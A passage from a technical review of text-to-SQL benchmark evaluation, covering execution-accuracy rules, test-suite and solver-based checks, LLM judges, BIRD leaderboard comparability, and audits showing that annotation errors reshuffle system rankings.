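| Medium | 1.9 | 8.0 | 5.9 | 8.2 |
| Hard | 4.4 | 12.1 | 8.0 | 10.3 |
| Extra hard | 3.2 | 8.2 | 11.0 | 17.6 |
| All | 2.6 | 8.1 | 6.5 | 9.0 |

Exact match wrongly accepted only 0.5% on average. That figure comes from a repaired version of the metric, because a bug in Spider's official script made it ignore join conditions. With the bug, Kendall's τ between the exact-match and test-suite rankings of the 21 systems was only 0.40. The repair raised it to 0.91. The τ between the one-database EX and test-suite rankings was 0.98, but it fell to 0.82 on the extra-hard questions.

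The average EX error of 6.5 points is larger than any gap between the leading systems in NL2SQL360. This error could change their ranking because systems gain different amounts from incorrect queries that pass by chance, as Codex and T5 did in 2022.

The EM rates almost certainly don't apply to prompted systems. The 21 submissions date from 2020 or earlier, before researchers began prompting general models for Spider, and systems trained on Spider write SQL in its style. C3's EX is 35.1 points above its EM. Wrong queries that happen to return the right result can plausibly explain only part of that gap, so EM must reject correct C3 queries far more often than 2.6% of the time.

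Test suites miss some errors too. Suppose the gold query for "Which pet is the oldest?" returns every pet that has no older pet, while the predicted query sorts by age and keeps one row. Their results differ only when two or more pets tie for oldest, and Zhong and colleagues' method may never generate a database with such a tie.

ParSEval, a tool from Simon Fraser University, breaks the gold query into operations such as filtering, joining and grouping, then builds data that makes each operation behave in different ways. For example, the data includes rows that pass a filter and rows that fail it, repeated rows, and groups of different sizes. In their 2025 paper on the method, Chen and colleagues report that it detected at least 8% more non-equivalent queries than earlier methods based on test databases, and ran 21 times faster.

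Klopfenstein, He and colleagues (2025), in *SPOTIT*, went further and searched for a counterexample for each prediction. Their program translates the gold query and the prediction into logical formulas. A solver then looks for a database with at most five rows per table on which the results differ, and the program runs both queries on that database to confirm it. They applied this to ten systems on BIRD's development set, and scores fell by 10.2 to 14.3 points:

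| System | Use | EX (%) | Rank | EX after the search (%) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSC-SQL-32B | fine-tuned | 71.3 | 1 | 57.8 | 4 |
| Alpha-SQL-32B | prompted | 69.4 | 3 | 55.0 | 6 |
| RSL-SQL, GPT-4o | prompted | 67.7 | 6 | 55.8 | 5 |
| OmniSQL-32B | fine-tuned | 66.9 | 7 | 54.0 | 7 |

The search does not clearly favor prompted or fine-tuned systems, but it changes their ranking. A second version of another system, GenaSQL, moved from second place to first.

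These drops overstate how many predictions were wrong. Klopfenstein and colleagues examined 50 of CSC-SQL's rejected queries and attributed only 26% of the rejections to wrong predictions. They attributed another 10% to ambiguous questions and most of the rest to faulty gold queries. If the sample is representative, wrong predictions account for about 3.5 of the 13.5 points CSC-SQL lost. A stricter test of agreement with the gold query can therefore make a score less accurate when the gold query is wrong.

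### Different rules for execution accuracy

Two scoring scripts can give the same predictions different EX scores, even on the same database. *SIRIUS-SQL* (2026) notes that BIRD's official script requires columns in the same order as in the gold result, while Spider's ignores column order. If the receptionist asks for owners' names and towns, and the gold result lists names first, a result that lists towns first passes under Spider's script but fails under BIRD's.

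BIRD is more lenient about rows because it treats results as sets. *UniQL* (2026), a benchmark covering several SQL dialects, matches rows one to one and rejects a prediction if any are left over. It also checks row order when the question calls for sorting. *ABISS* (2026), which tests systems through conversations with an agent, ignores row order but allows extra columns that don't change the answer.

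Text2SQL-Eval, the toolkit that Hassanzadeh and colleagues released in 2026, offers several versions of EX. The basic version requires identical results, including row order when sorting is required. One variant gives no credit when both results are empty, and another also allows missing or extra columns.

| Difference from the gold result | Accepted by | Rejected by |
|---|---|---|
| Columns in another order | Spider, *ABISS* | BIRD |
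| One row repeated | BIRD | *UniQL* |
| Wrong order where the question asks for sorting | BIRD, *ABISS* | *UniQL*, Text2SQL-Eval's basic EX |
| A harmless extra column | *ABISS*, Text2SQL-Eval's most lenient EX | BIRD, Text2SQL-Eval's basic EX |
| None, because both results are empty | BIRD, Text2SQL-Eval's basic EX | Text2SQL-Eval's non-empty EX |

None of these rules is right for every question. A receptionist who asks which owners to phone doesn't care whether Ines appears twice, but one who asks for a row per visit does. *Fundamental Challenges in Evaluating Text2SQL Solutions and Detecting Their Limitations* (2025) points out that always ignoring duplicates when scoring assumes one interpretation of the question.

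Chen and colleagues present the 2026 version of ParSEval as an interactive tool that lets users decide whether repeated rows count and which rules the generated databases must obey. These settings interact. The nested query for the receptionist's question is equivalent to the gold query as long as each owner has a distinct `owner_id`. If the tool may generate two owners in Leith with the same `owner_id`, the join can list a pet twice where the nested query lists it once. The prediction then fails only if repeated rows count.

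### Correct answers that execution accuracy rejects

Pourreza and Rafiei's blind evaluation had already shown that execution accuracy can underrate a prompted system. Its two judges compared reasons where they disagreed, and only four of the 102 questions remained in dispute. Ties are a common cause of this problem. Pourreza and Rafiei found that 22.6% of Spider's development queries and 20.9% of BIRD's could return different rows depending on how ties are broken.

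Judging by hand is slow, so *ROSE* (Pei, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model instead. If a prediction's result differs from the gold result, the model first judges whether the prediction answers the question, without seeing the gold query. A second step then uses the gold query to check the prediction for flaws, and can also find that the gold query is wrong or the question is ambiguous. If the results match, only the second step applies, to catch wrong predictions that matched by chance.

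With OpenAI's o3 as the judge, ROSE matched human experts' judgments on 91.8% of 585 predictions, compared with 55.9% for EX. The published statistics imply that only about 30% of these predictions had passed EX, so the set contains unusually many disputed cases and the EX figure is not typical of a whole benchmark. The set also leaves out predictions on which two experts disagreed, which probably makes the judge look more reliable than it is.

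Pei and colleagues then rescored 19 systems on BIRD's Mini-Dev set of 500 questions:

| System | Use | EX (%) | ROSE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | zero-shot | 55.7 | 88.9 |
| RSL-SQL, GPT-4o | prompted | 66.9 | 81.9 |
| Alpha-SQL-32B | prompted | 69.4 | 81.1 |
| OmniSQL-32B | fine-tuned | 68.9 | 79.5 |
| CSC-SQL-32B | fine-tuned | 71.5 | 78.3 |
| DAIL-SQL, GPT-4 | prompted | 48.8 | 55.6 |
| CodeS-15B | fine-tuned | 50.8 | 49.0 |

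CSC-SQL leads GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025, by 15.8 points on EX but trails it by 10.7 on ROSE. Pei and colleagues attribute this to style. They argue that systems trained on BIRD learn its annotators' habits, which raises their EX scores, while a strong general model writes correct queries in its own style. OmniSQL, which was trained mostly on synthetic data, fits this explanation because it gains more than CSC-SQL does from the switch from EX to ROSE.

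The size of GPT-5's lead is less certain. The judge, o3, comes from the same company, and the expert-labelled set contained none of GPT-5's predictions, so o3 might score them too highly. Repeating the ranking with a judge from another developer would test this.

Two systems from NL2SQL360 also rank differently on the two metrics. CodeS-15B is 2.0 points ahead of DAIL-SQL on EX but 6.6 points behind it on ROSE. With 500 questions, CodeS-15B's lead on EX is within one standard error, while DAIL-SQL's lead on ROSE is about two standard errors. The advantage of fine-tuning that Li and colleagues found on BIRD in 2024 may therefore come more from the metric than from the quality of the answers, at least for this pair.

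## What differs between entries on the BIRD leaderboard

NL2SQL360 scored every system with the same program, as BIRD's public leaderboard does for every team that enters. Teams submit by email, and BIRD's maintainers usually return a score on the hidden test set within ten days. Each team chooses its base model, training data, prompt and amount of computation, and the leaderboard records little of this. In July 2024, BIRD's main table had columns for the model's size and for external knowledge, but none for fine-tuning, the prompt or the number of model calls. The size was listed as "unknown" for 23 of the 39 entries.

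The best test score in that table was 71.83%. *Putting Task Expertise into RL*, a post by Thinking Machines, an AI company that offers fine-tuning, reports that the record was 82% by August 2026. The record had probably barely changed since December 2025. CodingFleet's *Best AI models for SQL database coding in 2026* gives that date for an 81.95% entry from AT&T, a pipeline called AskData that uses GPT-4o.

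### External knowledge

A few teams entered the same system twice, with and without BIRD's hints, so the leaderboard itself shows how much the hints matter:

| System | Dev set, no hints (%) | Dev set, hints (%) | Test set, no hints (%) | Test set, hints (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-3B, fine-tuned | 10.37 | 23.34 | 11.17 | 24.05 |
| Codex | 25.42 | 34.35 | 24.86 | 36.47 |
| ChatGPT | 24.05 | 37.22 | 26.77 | 39.30 |
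| ExSL with granite-20b-code | 51.69 | 65.38 | 57.13 | 67.86 |

T5-3B more than doubles its score when given hints. On the development set, Codex leads it by 15.1 points when neither has hints and by 11.0 when both do. A reader who overlooked the column showing which entries used hints, and compared T5-3B with hints to Codex without them, would see a lead of only 2.1 points for Codex.

The hints still matter for much stronger systems. ExSL, an IBM system from May 2024, scores 10.7 points lower on the test set without them. Its score without hints is 57.13, just above the 55.90 that DIN-SQL scored with them. When both systems have hints, ExSL leads by 12.0 points.

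ExSL was the only system entered without hints after March 2023, so differences in hint use are rarely a problem when comparing recent entries. Hints matter more to a company estimating how well a system will work on its own data, where nobody may have written a hint for each question.

### Versions of the development set

Cleaning the development set in September 2023 raised GPT-4's score from 46.35 to 49.15 and ChatGPT's from 37.22 to 42.24, which reduced GPT-4's lead from 9.1 points to 6.9. In July 2024, the leaderboard still listed the old scores in the same column as those of systems entered after the cleaning. DAIL-SQL, which entered in November 2023 with 54.76, therefore appears to be 8.4 points ahead of plain GPT-4, but its lead over GPT-4's score on the cleaned set is 5.6 points.

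*Open-SQL Framework* reports that a fine-tuned Code Llama beat GPT-4 by 48.2% to 46.4%, but this result may also depend on using the old figure for GPT-4. If Chen and colleagues tested their model on the cleaned questions, they should have compared it with GPT-4's score of 49.15% on those questions, which is slightly higher than Code Llama's.

BIRD has also changed how it scores ties. Since July 2023, it has accepted queries that return either one of several tied rows or all of them. The Codex and ChatGPT entries are older than this rule.

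BIRD (2025) describes a larger revision, released on 6 November 2025. Five doctoral researchers led a team that checked every question in the development set, reworded ambiguous ones, made the hints more precise and corrected gold queries. Some answers may still be hard to match. For example, the sample question on the release page asks for four facts about a school, but its gold query returns ten columns.

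Development scores from before and after this revision are hard to compare. *A State-of-the-Art SQL Reasoning Model using RLVR* (2025), from the data company Databricks, reports a score of 64.80 on the older set for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model from Alibaba. BIRD's maintainers measured 60.95 on the new set, but they also used a different prompt, so either change could explain the 3.9-point drop.

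Two teams that trained on BIRD may have used different data, because BIRD now offers a filtered training set of about 6,600 examples, compared with 9,428 in the original.

### The track for single trained models

Until August 2024 the leaderboard also ranked systems by an efficiency score, VES, which gave a correct query more credit the faster it ran compared with the gold query. BIRD dropped VES because this credit had no upper limit, so a few extremely fast queries could hide the fact that most were slower than the gold queries. ExSL ranked first on VES and fourth on execution accuracy. VES measured only the running time of the finished query, so the number of model calls a system made to write it didn't affect the score.

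BIRD now has a separate ranking, the Single Trained Model Track. According to *A new top score* (Pourreza and Kubik, 2025), it restricts complex preprocessing, retrieval and agent frameworks but allows self-consistency. It sorts entries into three classes by the number of queries they sample per question: "few" (1 to 7), "many" (8 to 32) and "scale" (more than 32).

Self-consistency makes a fairly regular difference for the trained models that have scores both with and without it:

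| System | One query, test EX (%) | Self-consistency, test EX (%) | Gain | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Databricks-RLVR-32B | 73.56 | 75.68 | 2.1 | 7 |
| Arctic-Text2SQL-R1-32B | 71.83 | 73.84 | 2.0 | 1–7 |
| Arctic-Text2SQL-R1-14B | 70.04 | 72.22 | 2.2 | 1–7 |
| Arctic-Text2SQL-R1-7B | 68.47 | 70.43 | 2.0 | 1–7 |

Databricks' 32-billion-parameter model scores 1.7 points higher than Snowflake's Arctic model of the same size when each generates one query per question, and 1.8 points higher when each generates several and uses self-consistency to choose one. Comparing Snowflake's score with self-consistency (73.84) to Databricks' score without it (73.56) would reverse the order. Each score has a standard error of about one point, so even the like-for-like differences could be due to chance.

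The classes are wide, so an entry under "few" may have used one sample or seven, and seven cost about seven times as much. Thinking Machines puts its own text-to-SQL model at $0.035 per question for one sample and $0.56 for sixteen. More samples don't guarantee a high score. SIFT-32B used more than 32 samples and scored 70.93, less than Arctic's 32B model scored with one. The classes are also based only on the number of queries, not on how much text a model writes before each one, and a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before a single answer.

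Pourreza (who had built the prompted pipeline DIN-SQL in 2023) and Kubik defend the track, arguing that it isolates the model's own ability. A team can raise its score by retrieving similar examples or adding a second model to choose among answers, which makes it hard to tell how good the underlying model is. A better model should also improve any pipeline built around it. Their argument seems right, and the track removes one large source of variation, but entries can still differ in their base models, training data and prompts.

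### Training behind the single-model scores

Snowflake's *Smaller Models, Smarter SQL* describes how Arctic-Text2SQL-R1 learned from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards a model when a program confirms its answer. For each training question the model writes a group of queries, and a program runs them all. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Agentar-Scale-SQL*, who adopted Arctic's reward for a system of their own, give it as

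- 1 if the result matches that of the gold query,
- 0.1 if the query runs but returns something else,
- 0 if it does not run.

Suppose the model writes four queries for the receptionist's question. Two return Biscuit and Pickle, one has 'Perth' instead of 'Leith', and one uses a column that does not exist. The rewards are 1, 1, 0.1 and 0, which average 0.525. Training then makes the two queries above the average more probable and the two below it less probable.

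RLVR rewards any query with the right result, even the faulty one with `> 5`, because the reward uses the same comparison as execution accuracy. It therefore does not push a model toward the annotators' wording, as ordinary fine-tuning does. It trains the model on the leaderboard's own metric, including the requirements about which columns to return, whereas a general model gets such training only if its developer included similar data.

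Snowflake's Arctic and the Databricks model both build on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, so they are more alike than most pairs on the leaderboard, but their training differed. Databricks used only BIRD's training set. Snowflake used BIRD, Spider and synthetic questions, and started from OmniSQL-32B, a version of the Qwen model that others had already fine-tuned for SQL.

Snowflake also published tests in which it changed one thing at a time. These are scores on BIRD's development set:

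| Change | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding unfiltered synthetic data (14B model) | 64.9 | 64.6 |
| Adding filtered synthetic data (14B model) | 64.9 | 66.5 |
| Starting from OmniSQL instead of Qwen2.5-Coder | 66.6 | 67.9 |
| Using a modified OmniSQL prompt instead of Snowflake's own | 67.9 | 70.5 |

The prompt made the largest difference, 2.6 points, which is more than self-consistency added and more than the gap between Arctic and Databricks. The track has no standard prompt, so a team with a weaker model can rank higher by writing a better prompt.

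Differences between entries can greatly distort an estimate of what training adds. BIRD's maintainers tested a range of models without training them for the task, using the same prompt, adapted from the Arctic project, for all of them. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 58.36 on the test set. Databricks' trained version of the model scored 73.56 with one query, so training appears to have added 15.2 points. But Databricks' own scores before and after training, on the development set, are 64.80 and 70.80, a gain of 6.0.

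The smaller figure is the better estimate because one team measured both scores on the same questions. The untrained model may have done badly with BIRD's shared prompt. The version with 14 billion parameters scored 58.86 with that prompt, slightly higher than the one with 32 billion.

### A pipeline with 17 candidates

Agentar-Scale-SQL, which Wang and colleagues built at Ant Group, scored 81.67 on the test set and ranked first on the overall leaderboard in November 2025. It combines prompting with fine-tuning and uses far more computation than the single-model entries.

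For each question, one model picks out keywords, which the system uses to look up matching values in the database. The system also retrieves similar solved questions from BIRD's training set. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 are prompted with these examples and write nine queries between them, while a version of OmniSQL-32B trained further with RLVR writes eight. Gemini 2.5 Pro then repairs queries that don't run and checks the others for logical errors.

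To choose among the candidates, the system groups those with the same result and keeps one from each group. A second trained model with 32 billion parameters compares every pair, and the query with the most wins becomes the answer. For m different results, this takes m(m − 1)/2 comparisons. Five results therefore require ten, in addition to the 17 calls to write queries and about five to revise them. Counting only the candidates misses roughly half of the computation in this example.

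| Entry | Base model | Candidates per question | Dev set (%) | Test set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentar-Scale-SQL | Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, OmniSQL-32B | 17, plus repair and selection | 74.90 | 81.67 |
| Gemini-SQL2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | not disclosed | not disclosed | 80.04 |
| Gemini-SQL, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1–7 | 72.62 | 76.13 |
| Databricks-RLVR-32B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 7 | not given | 75.68 |
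| Arctic-Text2SQL-R1-32B | OmniSQL-32B | 1–7 | 72.20 | 73.84 |

Agentar-Scale-SQL leads the first Gemini-SQL by 5.5 points on the test set but by only 2.3 on the development set. CHASE-SQL, another pipeline that uses Gemini, has the same development score as Agentar-Scale-SQL, 74.90, but its test score of 76.02 is 5.7 points lower. Chance alone is unlikely to produce such a gap, and Wang and colleagues offer no explanation. A team with only a development score can't assume that it would rank the same on the test set.

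Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the system and scored the rest on the development set:

| Version | EX (%) |
|---|---|
| Full system | 74.90 |
| No repair or revision | 74.38 |
| Majority vote instead of pairwise comparison | 73.08 |
| Only the trained model writes queries | 71.12 |
| Only the prompted models write queries | 70.01 |

The last two rows come close to a direct comparison of prompting and fine-tuning, since both versions use the same repairs and the same selector. The trained 32-billion-parameter model scores 1.1 points, or 17 questions, higher than two of the strongest general models of 2025, though this difference could be due to chance. On the questions BIRD labels challenging, the prompted models lead by about four. The comparison is not fully direct because the prompted models retrieve examples from BIRD's training set and a trained model still selects the answer.

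The prompted models produced at least one correct query for 81.36% of the questions, compared with 75.88% for the trained model, but the selector was less likely to pick out a correct query from theirs. Together, the two groups produced a correct query for 84.29% of the questions. The full system scored 74.90%, so for about one question in eleven it had a correct query but chose an incorrect one.

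All this makes the system slow and costly to run, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They report that their business customers care more about accuracy and will accept a delay of several seconds for a complex question.

### Google's chart of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, Google Research announced Gemini-SQL2, a text-to-SQL system built on its Gemini 3.1 Pro model, with a score of 80.04% on the single-model track. This is 1.6 points below Agentar-Scale-SQL, and the difference could be due to chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro is newer than the Gemini 2.5 Pro used in Agentar-Scale-SQL, so the small gap doesn't show that a single model has caught up with the pipelines.

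Google's announcement included a chart that placed Gemini-SQL2 above OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The chart gives a number only for Gemini-SQL2, 80.04, so journalists had to estimate the other scores from their positions. The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin* puts GPT-5.5 at about 72.8 and Claude Opus 4.6 at about 70.9. An article reposted in AI Radar's *Google 发布 Gemini-SQL2* gives 72.5 and 70.1. The second pair may be more accurate, because the same article's estimates for Databricks and Arctic, 75.7 and 73.9, are close to their exact scores of 75.68 and 73.84.

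Google disclosed much less about Gemini-SQL2 and the two general models than Databricks and Snowflake did about their own models, which are also on the chart:

| System | EX (%) | Training for text-to-SQL | Queries per question | Reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-SQL2 | 80.04 | not disclosed | not disclosed | not disclosed |
| Databricks-RLVR-32B | 75.68 | BIRD's training set | 7 | no such setting |
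| Arctic-Text2SQL-R1-32B | 73.84 | BIRD, Spider, synthetic data | 1–7 | no such setting |
| GPT-5.5 | about 72.5–72.8 | presumably none | not disclosed | "xhigh" |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 70.1–70.9 | presumably none | not disclosed | not disclosed |

The name of the track implies that Google trained Gemini-SQL2 for the task, and it certainly trained the first Gemini-SQL. Pourreza and Kubik explain that, for the first model, they ran BIRD's training queries and discarded any that failed or returned nothing, then had several language models check that each remaining query answered its question. They fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro on the queries that passed, along with related tasks such as planning and correcting its own output. Google released no paper, model card or public version of Gemini-SQL2 with the announcement, so outsiders could not check whether Google had trained it the same way.

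Google did not publish the prompts for the general models either, or the number of examples in them. The "xhigh" in GPT-5.5's label is a setting that makes the model reason for longer. Claude Opus 4.6 has a comparable "max" setting, according to *Gemini Takes the Lead*, but the chart lists no setting for it. If Claude ran at a lower setting, its score is probably too low for a fair comparison with GPT-5.5. Anthropic had also released a newer model, Opus 4.8, in May, and by August Thinking Machines was using Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as its examples of frontier models.

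Gemini-SQL2 leads GPT-5.5 by about 7.5 points. On the 32-billion-parameter models, self-consistency added about 2.0 points and a better prompt added 2.6. If Gemini-SQL2 gained as much from both, and GPT-5.5 used neither, they would account for more than half of the lead. This is a rough estimate, since the effects may differ for larger models and the combined gain need not equal the sum of the two. The leaderboard's metric, execution accuracy, probably also favors Gemini-SQL2. Pei and colleagues found that a system trained on BIRD beat GPT-5 on execution accuracy but lost to it when a judge accepted any reasonable answer.

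The chart is even weaker evidence on whether Google's general models write better SQL than its competitors' models. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, Gemini-SQL scored 77.14 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 66.85, but Gemini-SQL is a fine-tuned system and the Claude model was not trained for the task. CodingFleet mislabels Gemini-SQL as a "Baseline LLM" and concludes from these scores that Gemini "dominates" text-to-SQL.

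BIRD's runs with a shared prompt are a fairer test of that claim. In November 2025 they gave these scores on the test set:

| Model, not trained for the task | Test EX (%) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67.02 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 66.74 |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.96 |
| GPT-5 | 64.34 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.00 |

Google's best model still leads Anthropic's, but by 3.4 points instead of ten. Most of these models score close together. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024, is only 1.3 points behind GPT-5. However, one prompt may not suit every model equally well.

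Google's chart has no labelled point for Gemini 3.1 Pro without the text-to-SQL training. Testing that model with the same prompt and number of samples as Gemini-SQL2 would show how much the training added. Comparing it with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 as general models would require the same prompt and number of samples for all three.

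## Sixteen systems rescored on corrected answers, 2026

BIRD's leaderboard scores every system against the same gold queries, some of which are wrong. When the gold query is wrong, a system loses a point if it answers correctly and gains one if it makes the annotator's mistake. If these errors affected all systems equally, correcting them would not change the ranking. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested whether the ranking changes. They looked for errors in BIRD and Spider 2.0, corrected 100 BIRD questions, and scored 16 systems on those questions before and after the corrections.

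### The audit

Checking gold queries by hand is slow because the reviewer has to learn each database and often some of its subject matter. Jin and colleagues therefore built an AI reviewer, SAR-Agent, on OpenAI's o3 model. It receives the question, the hint, the gold query and the schema, and can run its own queries on the database over up to 30 steps. It then reports whether the gold query is right and whether the question is ambiguous.

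One BIRD question asks what percentage of the trading cards without a power value are available in French. The gold query joins the cards to a table of translations and counts the resulting rows, so it counts a card with six translations six times. SAR-Agent counted 31,053 cards without a power value, of which 14,892 had a French translation, or 48.0%. The gold query returns 13.0%, so a system that gave the correct answer got no credit.

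Two of the researchers independently checked each reported error, and all four discussed the cases on which those two disagreed. They then searched other questions on the same databases for the mistakes that kept recurring. For BIRD, they also added errors that SQL experts at the company Arcwise had found in 2024. They sorted the errors into four types, and one question can have several:

| Type of error | Example from BIRD | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
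|---|---|---|---|
| The gold query contradicts the question | The question excludes the ends of a range, but the query includes them | 77 | 37 |
| The gold query misreads the database | An event's budget covers several rows, but the query does not add them up | 152 | 44 |
| The query or hint gets the subject matter wrong | The hint equates grades 1 to 12 with "K-12", which includes kindergarten | 28 | 9 |
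| The question is ambiguous | "Doctor's diagnosis" could refer to a column in either of two tables | 78 | 18 |
| Questions with at least one error | | 263 of 498 (52.8%) | 76 of 121 (62.8%) |

The Mini-Dev figure is probably about right by the researchers' own definition of an error. SAR-Agent flagged 274 questions, and the researchers confirmed 228. It caught 138 of Arcwise's 161 errors, or 85.7%. If it caught the same share of all errors, the total would be 228/0.857, or about 266, close to the 263 in the table. This check assumes that the errors Arcwise missed were no harder for SAR-Agent to find than the ones Arcwise caught.

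The Spider 2.0 figure is less certain because it covers only the 121 questions with public gold queries. The figure for the other 426 may be higher or lower.

Some of the errors counted in the 52.8% error rate hardly affect scoring, so the rate is not the share of scores that are wrong. For example, some hints in BIRD say to calculate a patient's age by subtracting the year of birth from the current year. This gives the wrong age before the patient's birthday, but a system that follows the hint will still agree with the gold query. The audit also used the first version of Mini-Dev, so BIRD's November 2025 revision may have removed some of the errors.

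### Other audits of BIRD

Other audits of BIRD found lower error rates, partly because they counted different things:

- Wretblad, Riseby and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of Noise in Text-to-SQL*, checked all 106 development questions about a bank's data. They found problems in 49%, but this includes spelling mistakes and clumsy grammar in the questions. Only 21% of the gold queries were wrong. In samples of 20 questions from each of four other databases, the share with problems ranged from 15% to 45%.
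- Arcwise's 161 errors amount to 32.3% of Mini-Dev. Two authors of *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) inspected its corrections and found them sound.
- *MCI-SQL* (2026) describes a 15-day review of the development set that corrected 412 questions, or 26.9% of the 1,534. The largest group needed changes only to the SQL.

In *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation*, Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues (2026) at Google developed two ways for a language model to check a query without seeing the gold query. In one, the model translates the query back into ordinary language and compares the result with the question. For the receptionist's question, the faulty condition `pet.age > 5` would become "older than 5", which does not match "5 or over". In the other, the model makes up a small database, works out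 the answer directly from the question, and compares it with what the query returns.

These methods caught 64% of the errors made by a strong text-to-SQL system. Alrashed and colleagues also used them to audit the Spider, BIRD and KaggleDBQA benchmarks. They attribute over two-thirds of the system's apparent failures to flawed benchmark labels. Klopfenstein and colleagues had similarly blamed the benchmark for most of CSC-SQL's rejected queries. This share depends on the system as well as the benchmark, because bad labels account for more of a system's failures when it makes fewer real mistakes.

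### Changes in Spider 2.0

Spider 2.0 has a further problem, which is that its questions, gold queries and data have all changed since its release.

On 13 July 2025, the maintainers reworded questions to make them less ambiguous, including 71 of the 121 with public gold queries. An extended version of the paper by Jin and colleagues compares the questions before and after this change. The share with errors fell only from 66.1% to 62.8%, a drop of four questions, and the rewording introduced new errors in six. One of the six asks for the percentage of motorcyclist deaths among riders without helmets. Its new wording includes a formula that divides deaths by collisions, so the result could exceed 100% if some collisions killed more than one person. The maintainers updated the gold queries on 29 October 2025, but the audit used the 20 August queries, so its 62.8% applies to an older version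 of the benchmark.

The data can change even when the questions and gold queries do not, because some of Spider 2.0's databases are live. Emergence AI's *Spider2 Under the Microscope* examines 32 answers that did not match the expected results on Spider 2.0-Snow:

| Cause of the mismatch | Answers |
|---|---|
| The data had changed | 20 |
| Snowflake could not reproduce a result from another database product | 5 |
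| The database was no longer available | 3 |
| The query was wrong | 4 |

In one case the number of users had grown from 465 to 467, so a correct query no longer returned the expected number. In others, the data covers only a recent period, and the relevant rows had disappeared. If the company's diagnoses are right, a flawless system would fail 28 of the 547 tasks and lose about five points. But the company was explaining mismatches from its own evaluation, so it had a reason to blame the benchmark.

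Emergence AI also released a modified benchmark, Spider2-E, which drops the 23 tasks with changed or missing data and rejects queries that hard-code the expected answer. Scores on its 524 tasks are not comparable with scores on the original 547. Even two scores on the original are hard to compare if the runs were months apart, because the questions, gold queries and data may have changed between them.

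### Scores before and after correction

To measure how errors affect rankings, Jin and colleagues drew 100 questions at random from BIRD's development set and found that 48 needed correcting. They changed the gold query in 41 cases, the question in 19 and the hint in 17.

In six cases the researchers also changed the database, because a wrong query would still have returned the right result. One question asks which driver had the slowest third lap in the French Grand Prix. The database stores lap times as text, and the gold query sorts them that way, which puts "11:00" before "2:05". No lap in the data was long enough to reveal the mistake, so they added a driver with an eleven-minute lap. They also changed the question, which had not specified the year or whether to return the driver's name or ID.

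They then ran every system on BIRD's leaderboard that had public code and worked on their own computers, 16 in all. The last column of the table shows the results of a separate test, in which they corrected the gold queries but not the questions, hints or databases.

| System | Use | Base model | Original EX (%) | Rank | Corrected EX (%) | Rank | Only gold queries corrected, EX (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
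| Contextual-SQL | prompted | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 73 | 1 | 71 | 7 | 69 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | prompted | GPT-4o | 71 | 2 | 69 | 11 | 71 |
| CSC-SQL | fine-tuned | Qwen coder models, 32B and 7B | 67 | 3 | 74 | 6 | 70 |
| GSR | prompted | GPT-4o | 66 | 4 | 68 | 13 | 75 |
| Alpha-SQL | prompted | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 65 | 5 | 78 | 3 | 76 |
| GenaSQL | prompted | GPT-4o | 64 | 6 | 81 | 1 | 75 |
| CHESS | prompted | GPT-4o | 62 | 7 | 81 | 1 | 80 |
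| E-SQL | prompted | GPT-4o | 62 | 7 | 70 | 8 | 75 |
| OmniSQL | fine-tuned | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 60 | 9 | 69 | 11 | 71 |
| RSL-SQL | prompted | GPT-4o | 60 | 9 | 76 | 4 | 71 |
| DTS-SQL | fine-tuned | DeepSeek 7B | 60 | 9 | 56 | 15 | 58 |
| TA-SQL | prompted | GPT-4o | 59 | 12 | 70 | 8 | 74 |
| DIN-SQL | prompted | GPT-4o | 59 | 12 | 70 | 8 | 70 |
| MAC-SQL | prompted | GPT-4o | 58 | 14 | 75 | 5 | 70 |
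| DAIL-SQL | prompted | GPT-4o | 56 | 15 | 68 | 13 | 63 |
| SFT CodeS-15B | fine-tuned | open code model, 15B | 56 | 15 | 52 | 16 | 58 |

Twelve systems scored higher and four scored lower. CHESS, a pipeline that tests its candidate queries before choosing one, gained the most, 19 points, and rose from 7th to joint 1st. CodeS lost four points. OpenSearch-SQL lost only two points but fell from 2nd to 11th.

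Some of these systems differ from their leaderboard versions. Jin and colleagues ran DIN-SQL, DAIL-SQL, MAC-SQL and TA-SQL on GPT-4o instead of GPT-4 to save money, and they ran CHESS on GPT-4o because they had no access to Google's cloud. One advantage of these substitutions is that ten of the systems now share nearly the same base model. Those ten score between 68 and 81 on the corrected questions, so the design of a prompted system can still matter a good deal.

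To compare rankings, Jin and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation,

rₛ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of systems and d is the difference between a system's two ranks. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The ranking on the 100 original questions had a correlation of 0.85 with the leaderboard's ranking on the full development set, but only 0.32 with the ranking on the corrected questions. They conclude that the sample represents the full set well and that annotation errors make the leaderboard unreliable.

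### Which changes could be due to chance

A hundred questions is a small sample. CHESS's original score of 62% has a standard error of 4.9 points and a 95% confidence interval of about 52.5% to 71.5%. Every other system except Contextual-SQL had an original score inside that interval.

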